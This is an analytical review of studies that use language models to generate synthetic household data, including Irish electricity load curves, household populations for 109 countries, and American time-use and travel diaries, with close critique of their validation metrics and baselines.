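A planner who knows a country's average consumption could not correct the generated curves by keeping their shape and scaling them all by the same factor, because the person living alone would need a factor of about 3 and the family of four a factor of about 14. A single factor would make people living alone look like the heaviest users in the country.

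### What a generic curve would score

Takrouri and colleagues describe the match in timing as strong, but they don't report how well a curve drawn without any knowledge of Irish households would have matched. Such a curve does quite well for electricity use over a day, because most people in Ireland, as elsewhere, sleep at night and cook and watch television in the evening.

A rough calculation can treat real demand as a smooth wave with one peak and one trough a day. Compare this with a crude curve that is flat and low for twelve hours, then flat and high for twelve. The correlation between the two would be 0.90 if the crude curve were centred on the right hour, 0.78 if it were two hours early or late, and 0.64 if it were three hours off. Eighteen of the 20 published correlations are below 0.78.

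Real demand is not that smooth, and most homes also have a second, smaller peak, so the crude curve would do somewhat worse on the actual readings. It could still easily do as well as the generated curves, and it might do better. The researchers have the readings and could test this quickly. They could also check whether the generated curve for people living alone fits real people living alone better than it fits real families. If it doesn't, describing the household in the prompt has not made the timing more accurate.

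Real homes do differ in when they use electricity. In *A Clustering Approach to Domestic Electricity Load Profile Characterisation*, McLoughlin, Duffy and Conlon (2015) grouped the homes in the same trial by the shape of their daily electricity use and found ten patterns. The most common one covers only 28% of homes. Of the others, one has its main peak in the morning, a second has separate peaks in the morning, at lunch and in the evening, and a third peaks at half past ten at night. One pattern shows so little use all day that the homes were probably empty.

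Averages don't show this variety. If the generator had produced 50 identical copies of each group's average day, the correlation would have been 1 and the error zero, although no real group of homes behaves like that. Takrouri and colleagues acknowledge that averaging smooths out the differences between households. So the test covers only one part of distributional validity, whether the average is right. An engineer who wants to know how much the load on one street can vary also needs to know whether the generated households differ from each other as much as real ones do.

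### "Typical Irish working hours"

The audits probably reduce this variety further. The researchers print the log for one household, which includes a summer weekday that took two attempts. The first draft had the heating on, which the physical auditor rated as a serious problem. The cultural auditor also flagged the heating, along with the father's work schedule, which it described as "too long and doesn't match typical Irish working hours". The controller rejected the draft, mainly because of the heating, and instructed the generator to fix both problems. Its instructions gave Irish working hours as generally nine to five with a lunch break, and the second draft passed.

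The aim was to produce a range of Irish households, and some Irish fathers work long days, though nine to five may well be the most common answer. Farmers also keep different hours. In the trial, homes headed by a farmer reached their daily peak almost an hour and a half earlier than those headed by a senior manager or professional, other things being equal.

The effect on the data can be large even if the auditor is fairly tolerant. Suppose that, by its own probabilities, a model would give one father in five a long working day. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. At 1 it follows the model's probabilities, and below 1 it picks likely words more often. Takrouri and colleagues set the generator to 0.7, higher than the other five models, to encourage variety. But in a simple choice between a long day and an ordinary one, a temperature of 0.7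 cuts the long days from 20% to 0.2^(1/0.7) / (0.2^(1/0.7) + 0.8^(1/0.7)) = 12%. If the auditor rejects half of those and the generator writes new drafts until one passes, about 6% remain.

WattCouncil also has an optional memory that stores recurring problems with instructions for correcting them, and applies those instructions to later households. With the memory on, repeated complaints about long hours could lead WattCouncil to give every father in the dataset a nine-to-five schedule.

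An auditor who checks one household at a time would struggle to notice that long days had become too rare. The auditor would have to look at the whole set and know how common long days are in Ireland, which is the kind of information that comes from a survey.

The auditors flagged the heating in summer, but they also seem to have missed the more basic problem that the family heated its home with electricity. Fewer than 3% of the homes in the trial did so. General knowledge may be enough for an auditor to recognize that Irish summers don't call for much heating, but not that Irish homes mostly burn oil, gas or solid fuel.

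Checks on physical consistency are easier to defend because they don't require an opinion about how long fathers should work. They may not need a second model either. Takrouri and colleagues report that Shaylin Chetty and colleagues used fixed rules to check the output of a 2025 simulation of household behaviour.

The researchers never ran the generator without the auditors, so it is unknown whether the audits brought the generated curves closer to the meter readings. In their only experiment with part of the system removed, they replaced the generated weather with standard weather data, and electricity use hardly changed. They suggest that the audits partly explain the low summer demand in the generated curves, because the auditors kept making the generator turn off the heating and cooling.

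### Only Ireland

Takrouri and colleagues say that they tested only Ireland because they found no other dataset with enough detail about the people in the homes. Vogl, Kleinebrahm and colleagues raise a similar concern in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Occupant Modeling*, which covers models of household energy use in general and calls for open datasets and for validation that others can reproduce.

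So nobody has tested whether WattCouncil can distinguish one country's households from another's, even though it has a cultural auditor for that purpose. The researchers could run a first test without new data by generating Spanish households with the same members, houses and weather, and comparing them with the Irish readings. Spaniards eat dinner at a later clock time than the Irish, so the Spanish curves should fit worse. If they fit just as well, naming the country had little effect on the timing of the generated day.

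## Households generated for 109 countries from published totals

Takrouri and colleagues could check WattCouncil only against Irish homes. Jones, Dawson and Mills (2026), in *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis*, compared generated households with official figures for 109 countries and found close agreement. Each household is a group of people who live together, each with an age, a gender and a relationship to the head of the household. The households don't yet have daily schedules, which the researchers hope to add later. The researchers gave the model the official figures beforehand, so the agreement doesn't show whether it could have matched them unaided.

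### Why a list of people is not enough

A synthetic population is a set of invented people whose totals match those of a real place. Researchers use synthetic populations in agent-based models, which simulate each person separately to study combined results such as traffic jams or epidemics. These simulations often need whole households. For example, in an evacuation, a parent may have to collect the children before leaving. Gargiulo, Ternes and colleagues (2010) point out in *An Iterative Approach for Generating Statistically Realistic Populations of Households* that two populations with the same ages develop differently if people live in different kinds of household. Once the households are generated, modellers can add jobs, journeys or even generated answers to health questions.

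The obvious source of data on real households is census microdata, the individual records behind the published tables. Statistical offices rarely release all of these records, because a few details can identify a family. They usually publish a sample of 1 to 5% of the population, and only for large areas.

A small sample also misses many kinds of people. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, combined three Korean travel surveys into about a million records and drew 5% of them at random. The sample contained only 11.7% of the combinations of age, income, housing, work and other traits in the full set. About 44% of the people in the full set had a combination missing from the sample.

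Published totals are much easier to get. They show how many households have four members and how many people are in their thirties, but often not which of those people live together. Jones and colleagues use a language model to fill in the missing information.

### Ten households at a time

The method is a loop in which an ordinary program does the counting and the model writes the households.

1. The researchers enter the targets, which are the percentage of people in each age group and of each gender, and the percentage of households of each size and type.
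2. They specify the format of a record, such as an age between 0 and 120, and some rules. Every household must have exactly one head, no child may live alone, and parents must be older than their children.
3. The program sends the model a prompt with these instructions, the targets, and the percentages in the population generated so far.
4. The model writes a batch of households, usually ten.
5. The program checks each household, sends faulty ones back with an error message, and adds the valid ones to the population.
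6. It recalculates the percentages and sends the next prompt, until there are enough households.

Suppose the target is for 25% of households to have six or more members, but only 15 of the first 100 do. The next prompt includes both figures, and the model should then write more large households.

Jones and colleagues tried nine models and chose GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as a compromise between accuracy, speed and cost. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, matched the targets much more closely but took 129 minutes to generate 800 households, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. Newer models would probably do better than either. GPT-4o failed to produce a usable population with eight of fifteen rewordings of the prompt, mostly because its output was badly formatted.

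### How close the totals were

The main measure of error is the standardised root mean square error, or SRMSE. For a distribution with n categories, where p is the target share of a category and q is the generated share, it is

SRMSE = √[n × Σ(p − q)²]

A perfect match gives an SRMSE of 0. Suppose the target shares for households of 1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6 or more people are 10, 30, 35 and 25%, and the generated shares are 12, 31, 34 and 23%. The squared differences add up to 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.001, so the SRMSE is √(4 × 0.001) = 0.063. Dividing the SRMSE by the number of categories gives the typical error in each share, here 1.6 percentage points.

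Jones and colleagues took their target ages and genders from the United Nations' population estimates for 2023, and their target household sizes and types from a UN database that combines surveys and censuses. They dropped countries whose household data were from before 2010 or had more than 0.1% of values unknown. This left 108 countries, and they added the United Kingdom using data from its own census. Rich countries are underrepresented, and countries with no recent household data are missing because the method needs targets.

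The study generated 500 households for each country. The last column of the table converts the median SRMSE into a typical error per category, as in the example.

| Distribution | Categories | Median SRMSE | Highest SRMSE | Typical error at the median (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| Household size | 4 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.65 |
| Household composition | 7 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.9 |
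| Age | 9 | 0.128 | 0.491 | 1.4 |

The generated households match the target shares for household size more closely than a real survey of the same size would. In a random sample of 500 households from a country with the target shares in the example, chance alone would typically produce an SRMSE of √[4 × (1 − 0.285) / 500] = 0.076, where 0.285 is the sum of the squared target shares. This is about three times the study's median. The program kept showing the model which household sizes were underrepresented, so a low SRMSE here cannot be used in place of a survey's margin of error.

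### Following the figures and knowing them

The close agreement shows that GPT-4o can follow a country's statistics when they are in the prompt, but not that it could supply them itself. If the prompt had labelled Ghana's figures as Norway's, a model that followed instructions well would have produced a population similar to Ghana's and called it Norway's.

The model needed a lot of help even to match the target figures. In a preliminary experiment, Jones and colleagues gave it the targets but not the running percentages, and the generated population fitted the targets poorly. A model that writes one household at a time has no record of how many large families it has already written unless someone supplies the count.

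Tang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found the same with a similar loop in *LLMSynthor*. They tested the loop on invented shop purchases against a model that had examples in its prompt but no feedback. That model's customer ages were about 18 times as far from the target distribution as the loop's, even though almost every individual purchase it generated passed the plausibility checks.

The 109-country study includes no run without the published figures, so it can't show what a model already knows about a country's households. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health statistics without supplying the answers. No model got more than 31% right in any of five languages. On the same questions about Britain and the United States, the three strongest models got between 66 and 79% right in English. Anthropic's Claude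 Opus 5 then answered questions about all 54 African countries and got 96% right on culture but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect it did worse on statistics because official figures are mostly in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mainly from ordinary prose.

The marking allowed for rounding but not for rough guesses, so a model may have better rough knowledge of Nigerian families than these scores suggest. But rough knowledge would not produce errors of less than one percentage point in household size, so the accuracy in the 109-country study must have come mainly from the figures in the prompts.

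The errors may reveal more about what the model had learned, because they show where it departed from the figures it was given. The worst results were for Qatar, the Maldives and Jordan. Qatar and the Maldives have many more men than women because of migrant workers, and Jordan has a large refugee population. In Qatar, GPT-4o generated too many people under 20, although the prompts showed both the target and the current percentage. Jones and colleagues suggest it put too many children in each family or left out adult children living with their parents.

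Conflicting targets may also be part of the cause. The age figures cover everyone in Qatar, but household surveys often leave out workers' dormitories, so it may be impossible to fit all those men into ordinary households.

GPT-4o also generated too many people in their thirties and too few in their twenties in countries with young populations, such as Nigeria, Madagascar and Sudan. In Newcastle upon Tyne, in northern England, it again generated too many people in their thirties. Perhaps this is because parents in descriptions of families are so often in their thirties.

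### Who lives with whom in Newcastle

The model adds a plausible way of combining the published totals. The targets might call for a certain number of women in their sixties, children under ten and households of five. GPT-4o then groups people into households, such as a grandmother with two parents and two children, without a table of how often grandmothers live with their grandchildren. None of the nine models broke the rules about household heads, children living alone or parents' ages, so the combinations were at least possible.

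Jones and colleagues checked the joint distribution, or how often combinations of characteristics occur, against real data only in Newcastle. They generated 42,500 households there, with 97,238 people, using targets from the 2021 census. They then compared combinations of variables with census tables that the model had not been given, using R², which is 1 if the generated and real frequencies line up perfectly.

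Across twenty smaller runs of 800 households, the average R² was 0.95 for household size with gender, 0.67 for household size with composition, and 0.55 for age with composition. Household size with gender is the easiest combination to match because most household sizes contain roughly equal numbers of men and women. Age with composition, which scored lowest, matters most for simulating care or evacuation because it shows which age groups live in which kinds of household. The researchers don't report the R² for combining the correct totals at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the model.

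The chart originally published for these twenty runs showed a preliminary experiment instead. *Correction* (Jones, Dawson and Mills, 2026) replaced the chart in August 2026 and covers nothing else.

The researchers also compared age gaps between partners of opposite genders, which were not among the targets. In the census, the distribution of gaps has a single peak centred on couples in which the man is a year older. The generated distribution has two peaks, one with the man two years older and one with the woman two years older, and no couples are the same age. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) reports a similar but broader tendency for models given little information about people to reduce real variety to a few simplified types.

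GPT-4o also generated too many couples and too few households in the census's "other" category. Since the number of two-person households was right, Jones and colleagues infer that the model rarely wrote about two unrelated people sharing a home. The error in household composition hardly fell after the first 800 households, although the program sent roughly 4,000 more prompts showing the shortfall. The vague label "other" may have contributed.

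Generated data can match official totals and still have much larger errors in how characteristics combine. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) examined a million invented Korean adults published by the chip company Nvidia. Their ages, sexes and provinces closely matched official figures. But women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times the official figure, and the share of people in military service hardly varied with age, even though South Korea conscripts young men. Nvidia had stated that it did not model how sex, education and field of study jointly affect occupation.

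### Large families in Dar es Salaam

The method is designed for places without good statistics. Newcastle has excellent ones, so a case closer to the intended use is Dar es Salaam, in Tanzania. Jones and colleagues had age estimates for the city, household sizes for all of urban mainland Tanzania, and household types for the whole country, estimated from a 2015 survey.

One-person households made up 14.5% of all households in one source and 9.6% in another, and the generated population had 12.8%. Jones and colleagues see this as a sensible compromise, and it may be close to the truth. But a statistician would probably have preferred the newer figure, which also came from urban areas, and could have explained the choice, while the model's figure comes without an explanation.

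A more serious error was that GPT-4o generated too few large households. Under the targets, 900 of the 25,000 households (3.6%) should have had nine or more members, but GPT-4o produced about a dozen. Those 900 households would have held at least 8,100 people, or about one in twelve of the generated population. An epidemic simulation using this population would therefore leave out most of the households where an infection could reach the most people at once.

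Jones and colleagues suggest correcting such errors afterwards by giving some generated households more weight than others. In this case, each of the dozen large households would have to stand for about 70 others, so an epidemic model would contain many copies of the same few families.

Mistakes like this matter less when the results do not have to describe the real city. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) recommends using populations generated from published totals to test methods and explore hypothetical cases, not to replace surveys.

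### Doing it without a language model

Where microdata exist, iterative proportional updating (IPU) is a much cheaper alternative. It adjusts the weights of a sample of real households until the totals match the targets. Jones and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o for one Newcastle neighbourhood of 883 households. GPT-4o fitted age, gender and household size better, but IPU was so much better on composition (0.081 against 0.206) that its average error was lower. IPU took less than 1.5 seconds and cost almost nothing, while each GPT-4o run took 15 minutes and cost £1.91. IPU's households also contain real combinations of people, because they come from real records.

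But IPU could not have been used in Dar es Salaam, because it needs microdata and Jones and colleagues had none. A fairer comparison would be with older methods that also work without individual records, but the study does not include one.

Gargiulo and colleagues used such a method for two French municipalities. Their program first lists people with the right ages, then picks a household's size and the age of its head from census tables. It draws the partner's age from a national table of age gaps, and the children's ages from figures on mothers' ages when they give birth. If nobody of the required age is left on the list, it abandons the household and starts again. Because the age gaps come from a table, nothing in the method excludes couples of the same age.

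In *Generating a synthetic population of individuals in households*, Lenormand and Deffuant (2012) tested this approach on 1,310 French municipalities. It put 91.5% of people in the right category of age, activity and family role, compared with 86.9% for IPU with a sample of a quarter of all households. They had no complete set of real records, so they tested both methods against a population generated with the same approach.

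Some newer methods also do not use a language model. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) needs only published tables. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) combines such statistics with explicit logical rules so that each invented person is also consistent. With all these methods, a user can see which relationships came from data and which were assumed.

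Their weakness is that someone has to supply those relationships. Gargiulo and colleagues had no information on what they call complex households, such as two families sharing a home, so their program filled these at random with the remaining people. They warn that this could bias the results in places where several generations commonly live together. Language models are trained on text that describes such households, so a model might fill them more sensibly. That would be the best reason to use one, but Jones and colleagues checked who lives with whom only in Newcastle, where few households are complex.

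## Generated days compared with American time-use and travel diaries

The households generated from published totals have members but no daily schedules. Testing a generated day requires a record of a real one, and the United States has large collections of two kinds. Respondents to the American Time Use Survey account for a full 24 hours. Respondents to travel surveys report only their trips: when they left, where and how they went, and why. A travel diary treats the time between coming home and going out again as a single block, so it doesn't show who cooked or looked after the children.

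### Dividing up 1,440 minutes

*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against the time-use survey. The researchers took 4,307 respondents with recorded earnings, put each one's traits into a prompt, and asked the models how such a person would divide the 1,440 minutes of a typical day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. "Other" is whatever remains, so housework, childcare and shopping belong there. The real respondents averaged 247 minutes of work, 266 of leisure, 578 of sleep and personal care, and 349 of other activities.

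Qi and colleagues were less interested in these totals than in how much a trait such as marriage or a higher wage changes a person's day. They fitted the same formula to the real days and to each model's answers. It assumes that people divide their time to get the most out of it, and that an extra minute of an activity is worth less the more time they already spend on it. Every activity has a score, which is a constant plus a weight for each of the person's traits, and the scores determine the shares of the day:

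share of activity j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over all four activities

"Other" always has a score of zero, so a positive weight means that people with the trait spend more time on an activity relative to "other". The published formula omits the exponentials, which would leave "other" with no time at all. After adding them and coding men as 1 and women as 2, the published weights reproduce the observed averages.

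For a white man without a partner, of average age, education and earnings, the weights fitted to the diaries give scores of 0.326 − 0.324 = 0.002 for leisure, 0.677 − 0.064 = 0.613 for sleep and 0.076 − 0.221 = −0.145 for work. The exponentials of these scores are 1.002, 1.846 and 0.865. Adding 1 for "other" gives a total of 4.713, so his expected working time is 1,440 × 0.865 / 4.713 = 264 minutes. If he is married, the three scores fall by 0.249, 0.187 and 0.236, and "other" gains 54 minutes.

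The same calculation with the weights fitted to the answers of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, gives him a very different day.

| Minutes per day | Diaries, single | Diaries, married | Claude 3.7, single | Claude 3.7, married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 264 | 246 | 464 | 466 |
| Leisure | 306 | 282 | 293 | 269 |
| Sleep and personal care | 564 | 552 | 587 | 597 |
| Other | 306 | 360 | 96 | 108 |

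Claude 3.7 gives the man over three more hours of work than the diaries do, and most of that time comes out of "other". GPT-4o has a similar gap, with 133 minutes of "other" for the married man. These models leave little time for "other", which includes most of the housework.

Some of this difference is due to the prompt, which asked about a typical day, while a diary covers one actual day, which may be a Sunday. At least a quarter of the diary respondents recorded no work, and another quarter recorded 488 minutes or more. Nearly eight hours is therefore a poor estimate of the average day, although it is a sensible answer for a working day. The prompt also told the models to maximise their overall happiness, and diary respondents receive no such instruction.

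Qi and colleagues also plotted the distribution of minutes and found that the models' answers bunched at a few values, such as whole hours, while the real days varied widely. The models' answers also changed little from one group of people to another.

### How much the scores depend on 40 people

Qi and colleagues measure agreement with cosine similarity, which compares a model's list of weights for an activity with the list from the diaries. It is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated, and −1 if the proportions are the same but every sign is reversed. The table gives the similarities calculated from the published weights. The figures in brackets leave out the weights for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

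| Model | Work | Leisure | Sleep and personal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.63 (0.67) | 0.53 (0.48) |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.07) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.18 (0.49) | 0.42 (0.62) | −0.15 (0.07) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.09 (0.42) | 0.08 (0.42) | −0.24 (0.21) |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.24 (0.54) | −0.02 (0.69) | −0.35 (0.16) |

Claude 3.7 scores best on similarity, with 0.78 for work, and Qwen 2.5's scores are all negative. But the similarity score leaves out the constants, which largely determine how many minutes people work, so Claude 3.7 can have the best score for work and still be off by three hours. The correlations for Irish electricity use had the same weakness.

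The ranking of the other models depends on two very small groups in the sample, about 34 Native Americans and 8 Pacific Islanders. Qi and colleagues leave both groups out of their main charts because the numbers are too small, but still include the groups' weights when calculating the similarities. Without those weights, none of the 15 similarities is negative, and Qwen 2.5 moves from last place to ahead of GPT-4o on all three activities.

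Among the larger groups, the biggest errors concern Black and married respondents. In the diaries, other things being equal, Black respondents spent more time than white respondents on work, leisure and sleep, and less on "other". All five models had Black respondents spending less time on leisure, and DeepSeek-V3 had them spending less on all three activities, though several of these differences were close to zero. Married respondents in the diaries spent less time on work and more on "other", but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had them working slightly more.

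The result for married people is puzzling because the prompt that Qi and colleagues print gives the person's sex, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. If the models never received marital status, they could hardly have got its effect right. But GPT-4o's answers differ clearly between married and single people, so the printed prompt is probably incomplete.

Qi and colleagues then tried to correct GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 using 93 findings from academic papers on how marriage or race affects people's use of time. They added the three findings that best matched the person's profile to each prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For marriage, GPT-4o's similarity to the diaries rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to −0.02. For Black respondents, both models' scores rose slightly but remained strongly negative, at −0.78 for GPT-4o and −0.67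 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's starting score for Black respondents, −0.83, is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the published weights give about 0.40.

The retrieved findings were often irrelevant. For a 53-year-old married Black man with an advanced degree, all three findings were about African American teenagers in cities, including how little time they spent on homework. The prompt for a 30-year-old white woman also included one of these findings. A fuller collection of findings might have helped more.

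All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones might well do better, but the question they are given would still have to match what a diary records.

### Trips for invented residents of Connecticut

Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could write a person's weekday trips without any travel survey to learn from. They invented one resident for each of 2,143 small census areas in Connecticut. A program used the area's employment rate to randomly assign whether each resident had a job, then drew an age group that fit their job status and a number of cars that depended on local incomes and street density. It set household size to the area's average, rounded to a whole number, so very few of these residents can live alone.

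The prompt described the person and the neighbourhood but did not name the town or state. Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, then listed the day's trips, each with its start and end time, purpose, means of transport and distance.

Golrokh Amin and colleagues compared each generated diary with those of real people from the state's 2016–2017 travel survey. They looked for at least ten people with the same age group, employment status, number of cars, income level, area and household size, and dropped some of these traits when they found too few. Their "realism score" runs from 0 to 1 and is the unweighted average of four parts. The first part, for the number of trips, is 1 − |n − μ| / μ, or 0 if that is negative, where n is the number of trips in the generated diary and μ is the group's average. The others compare the purposes of the trips, the means of transport, and the time spent between trips,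 sorted into six bands.

These three parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If P and Q give the shares of each category and M is the average of the two, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. The researchers subtract it from 1, so a higher score means a closer match.

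Suppose half the people in a group drive everywhere and the other half walk, so the group's shares are 50% driving and 50% walking. A real driver's shares are 100% and 0%, and M, the average of the two distributions, is 75% and 25%. The divergence is ½ × 0.208 + ½ × 0.415 = 0.31, so the driver scores 0.69. An invented person who drives one way and walks back scores a perfect 1, although nobody in the group does that.

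The trip count has the same problem. Measured against the survey average of 3.72 trips a day, an invented person with four trips scores 0.92, while a real person who stays at home or makes eight trips scores 0. A model can do well by giving everyone an average day. Golrokh Amin and colleagues don't report how real diaries score, which would have shown what a good result looks like.

The researchers compared Llama 3 with classical transport models, which are standard statistical formulas that they fitted to the Connecticut survey itself. Llama 3's diaries scored an average of 0.692, and the classical models' diaries 0.628. Llama 3 did better on the purposes of trips, while the classical models did better on the number of trips and the time between them. When the researchers pooled all the diaries and compared them with the whole survey, Llama 3 also scored higher, at 0.779 to 0.706.

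That is a respectable result for a model that had not seen the survey, but Llama 3's lead over the classical models depends on how closely the comparison group resembles the person. When the group shared only the person's age and employment status, the median scores were 0.704 for Llama 3 and 0.496 for the classical models. When it shared five traits, the medians were 0.705 and 0.698. Llama 3's scores also varied less. Golrokh Amin and colleagues count this in its favour, but given how the score works, it may only mean that the diaries were too alike.

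The score also ignores how far and how long people travel. In seven runs, the people Llama 3 generated averaged 3.2 trips a day, 14% fewer than in the survey, and 6.5 miles per trip, compared with 5.1 in the survey. The researchers print three diaries as examples of coherent output, but the nine trips in them average 48 minutes, compared with 16 in the survey. One person takes 50 minutes to drive 3.1 miles for errands, roughly walking pace.

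### Getting a family to the same dinner

Each of those residents has a household size but no actual household. *Human Mobility Modeling with Household Coordination Activities under Limited Information* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates the days of a household's members one after another so that they fit together. The prompt for a husband's day includes his wife's day and any shared activity that still lacks a partner, such as a five o'clock shopping trip she was supposed to make with someone.

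The prompt also contains a good deal of survey information. It states that 35–45% of activities take place at home, that 20–25% are work, and that when people give someone a lift, they do so together with a member of their household 58.8% of the time. It also includes example days and specifies California in 2017. As the model generates days, a program counts the activities in each one and specifies how many the next should have.

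Liu and colleagues generated days for 500 Californians from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey and compared them with the survey's diaries. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the best results. These are its Jensen–Shannon divergences, where lower is better.

| | Type of activity | Start time | End time | Duration | Activities per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.110 |
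| With feedback | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

The number of activities improved the most, as one would expect, since the program steered it directly. The start and end times also came much closer to the survey, though nobody had told the model to correct them. Having a realistic number of activities in a day probably makes odd start and end times less likely.

Feedback had an even larger effect on whether household members' schedules matched. Without feedback, the generated schedules listed 1,732 activities as shared with other members of the household, but the other person's schedule contained the same activity in only 29.4% of cases. For example, a man's schedule might include dinner with his wife while hers had her at the gym. With feedback, 94.1% of 1,074 shared activities matched. The generated schedules for six countries had similar contradictions.

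Schedules can match each other and still be wrong, so the comparison with the survey matters more. The model did well in that comparison, but as in the 109-country study, the prompt already contained much of the answer.

### Training on real diaries

In *ActivityEditor*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model on the diaries themselves. One model drafts a day from a profile of 12 traits, and a second, small model edits the draft by adding, deleting, moving or replacing activities.

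To train the editor, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the flawed drafts and the same people's real diaries, and had it write out the reasoning that led from each draft to the real diary. The editor first learned to imitate this reasoning. In a second stage, the editor wrote eight versions of each day, and a program rewarded versions that filled 24 hours without gaps or overlaps and resembled the real diary.

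GPT-5.2 had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and this affected the reasoning. In the one example that Yang and colleagues print, the editor moves a woman's shopping trip to the late afternoon and gives as a reason that she is a mother. She did go shopping then, but being a mother probably doesn't explain the timing, since most mothers in the survey presumably did something else at half past four.

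The main measure is the number of quarter-hours, out of 96 in a day, in which the generated day has the same activity as the person's real diary. The data come from the same national travel survey and cover four states.

| Quarter-hours correct | GPT-5.2, no training | Household-coordination method | Editor, trained in the same state | Editor, trained in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 66.0% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 76.1% |
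| Arizona | 66.4% | 65.8% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Georgia | 58.3% | 59.3% | 65.5% | 73.6% |
| Oklahoma | 61.6% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 74.3% |

The two California figures for the editor come from separate experiments with the same kind of training, so differences of two or three points may not mean much, but training on real diaries clearly helped by more than that. The editor is built on Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, and it beat the far larger GPT-5.2 in every state. It also came closer on how long activities last.

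It is less clear how good a score of 66% or 76% is. A person who is out from eight to five spends 15 of 24 hours at home, so a program that wrote "home" in every slot would score 62.5% for that day, and 100% for anyone who stayed in. Yang and colleagues don't compare the models with such a program, which might well score as high as the untrained ones. They also require every day to begin and end at home at midnight, which rules out night shifts.

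In Georgia and Oklahoma, the editor trained on Californian diaries did better than the one trained on local diaries. The researchers attributed the weaker local results to a shortage of diaries. That may be true of Oklahoma, which has about 3,100 recorded periods at home, but Georgia has more than 25,000, over three times as many as Arizona, where local training worked best.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the link between people's traits and what they want to do holds across regions, so an editor trained in one place can work in places without data. But the editor may have succeeded simply because daily life differs little between the four states. The paper's charts show nearly the same mix of activities, usual length of each activity and number of activities per day in all of them. An editor trained only on Californians' days would therefore do well in Oklahoma. It would probably do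 worse in a country where people come home for lunch, shop daily on foot or rest in the afternoon.

### What each model had to go on

| | Supplied to the model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Traits of a real person | Time-use diaries |
| Golrokh Amin and colleagues | Traits of an invented person and a description of the neighbourhood | Travel diaries from Connecticut |
| Liu and colleagues | Traits, survey statistics, example days and the days of other household members | Travel diaries from California |
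| Yang and colleagues | Traits, after training on real diaries | Travel diaries from four states |

The four studies use different measures, so their scores can't be ranked against each other, except within the four-state comparison, which tested three of these approaches on the same people. There, the household-coordination method was about as accurate as GPT-5.2 with a profile alone, and training on diaries added between 4 and 15 points. The most accurate of the three approaches therefore needs thousands of real diaries. A statistical office that has those diaries can already publish the averages, but it might still want generated days, for instance to give researchers data that doesn't expose anyone's movements. An office without diaries can use only the designs that rely on a profile or a few statistics.

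### Newer models and household decisions

Most of the models in these tests are out of date. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 newer ones on 32 tasks built from six American household surveys, though the tasks cover economic decisions instead of daily schedules. A model receives a household's traits, its past answers and the state of the economy, and predicts an outcome such as next year's spending or whether an unemployed person will find work by next month.

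The researchers compared the models with two simple baselines, one that assumes nothing changes and one that uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. They trained the trees separately for each task. The trees ranked first among the 15 methods, with an average rank of 3.4. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was close behind at 3.8 without task-specific training, and the no-change baseline came 13th. On the numerical tasks, Fable 5.1's error was 12% lower than the no-change baseline's, and the trees' error was 19% lower.

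This is impressive for individual predictions, but the newer models still favour the most common answer. In one task, half of the unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, while the three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100% of them. They also missed every person who had stopped looking for work. In five of the nine tasks with categories, OpenAI's GPT-6 astra gave the most common answer for every case.

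If a forecaster must name one outcome per person, the likeliest is a good choice, but adding up those forecasts misrepresents the population. A simulated town built from them would have almost nobody finding a job, just as the energy planner's 100 households would all cook for seven o'clock. In principle, a researcher could ask for probabilities instead, but on the tasks where models gave probabilities, none beat the assumption that people would repeat their last answer.

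The models could also be wrong about amounts. When a survey asked households what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, the median answer was 5%, while the three leading models predicted 30 to 40%.

Training on real answers helped here as well. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, on about 100,000 survey records and averaged 16 predictions for each case. Its error was then slightly lower than Fable 5.1's on the kinds of numerical task it had been trained on. Training also improved its predictions on other tasks, about how households respond to events such as a tax rebate or a lost job, but they were still 13% worse than assuming no change, while Fable 5.1's were 14% better. A small trained model can therefore stand in for a survey that already exists, but the large model was safer for a new question.

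### Beyond the United States

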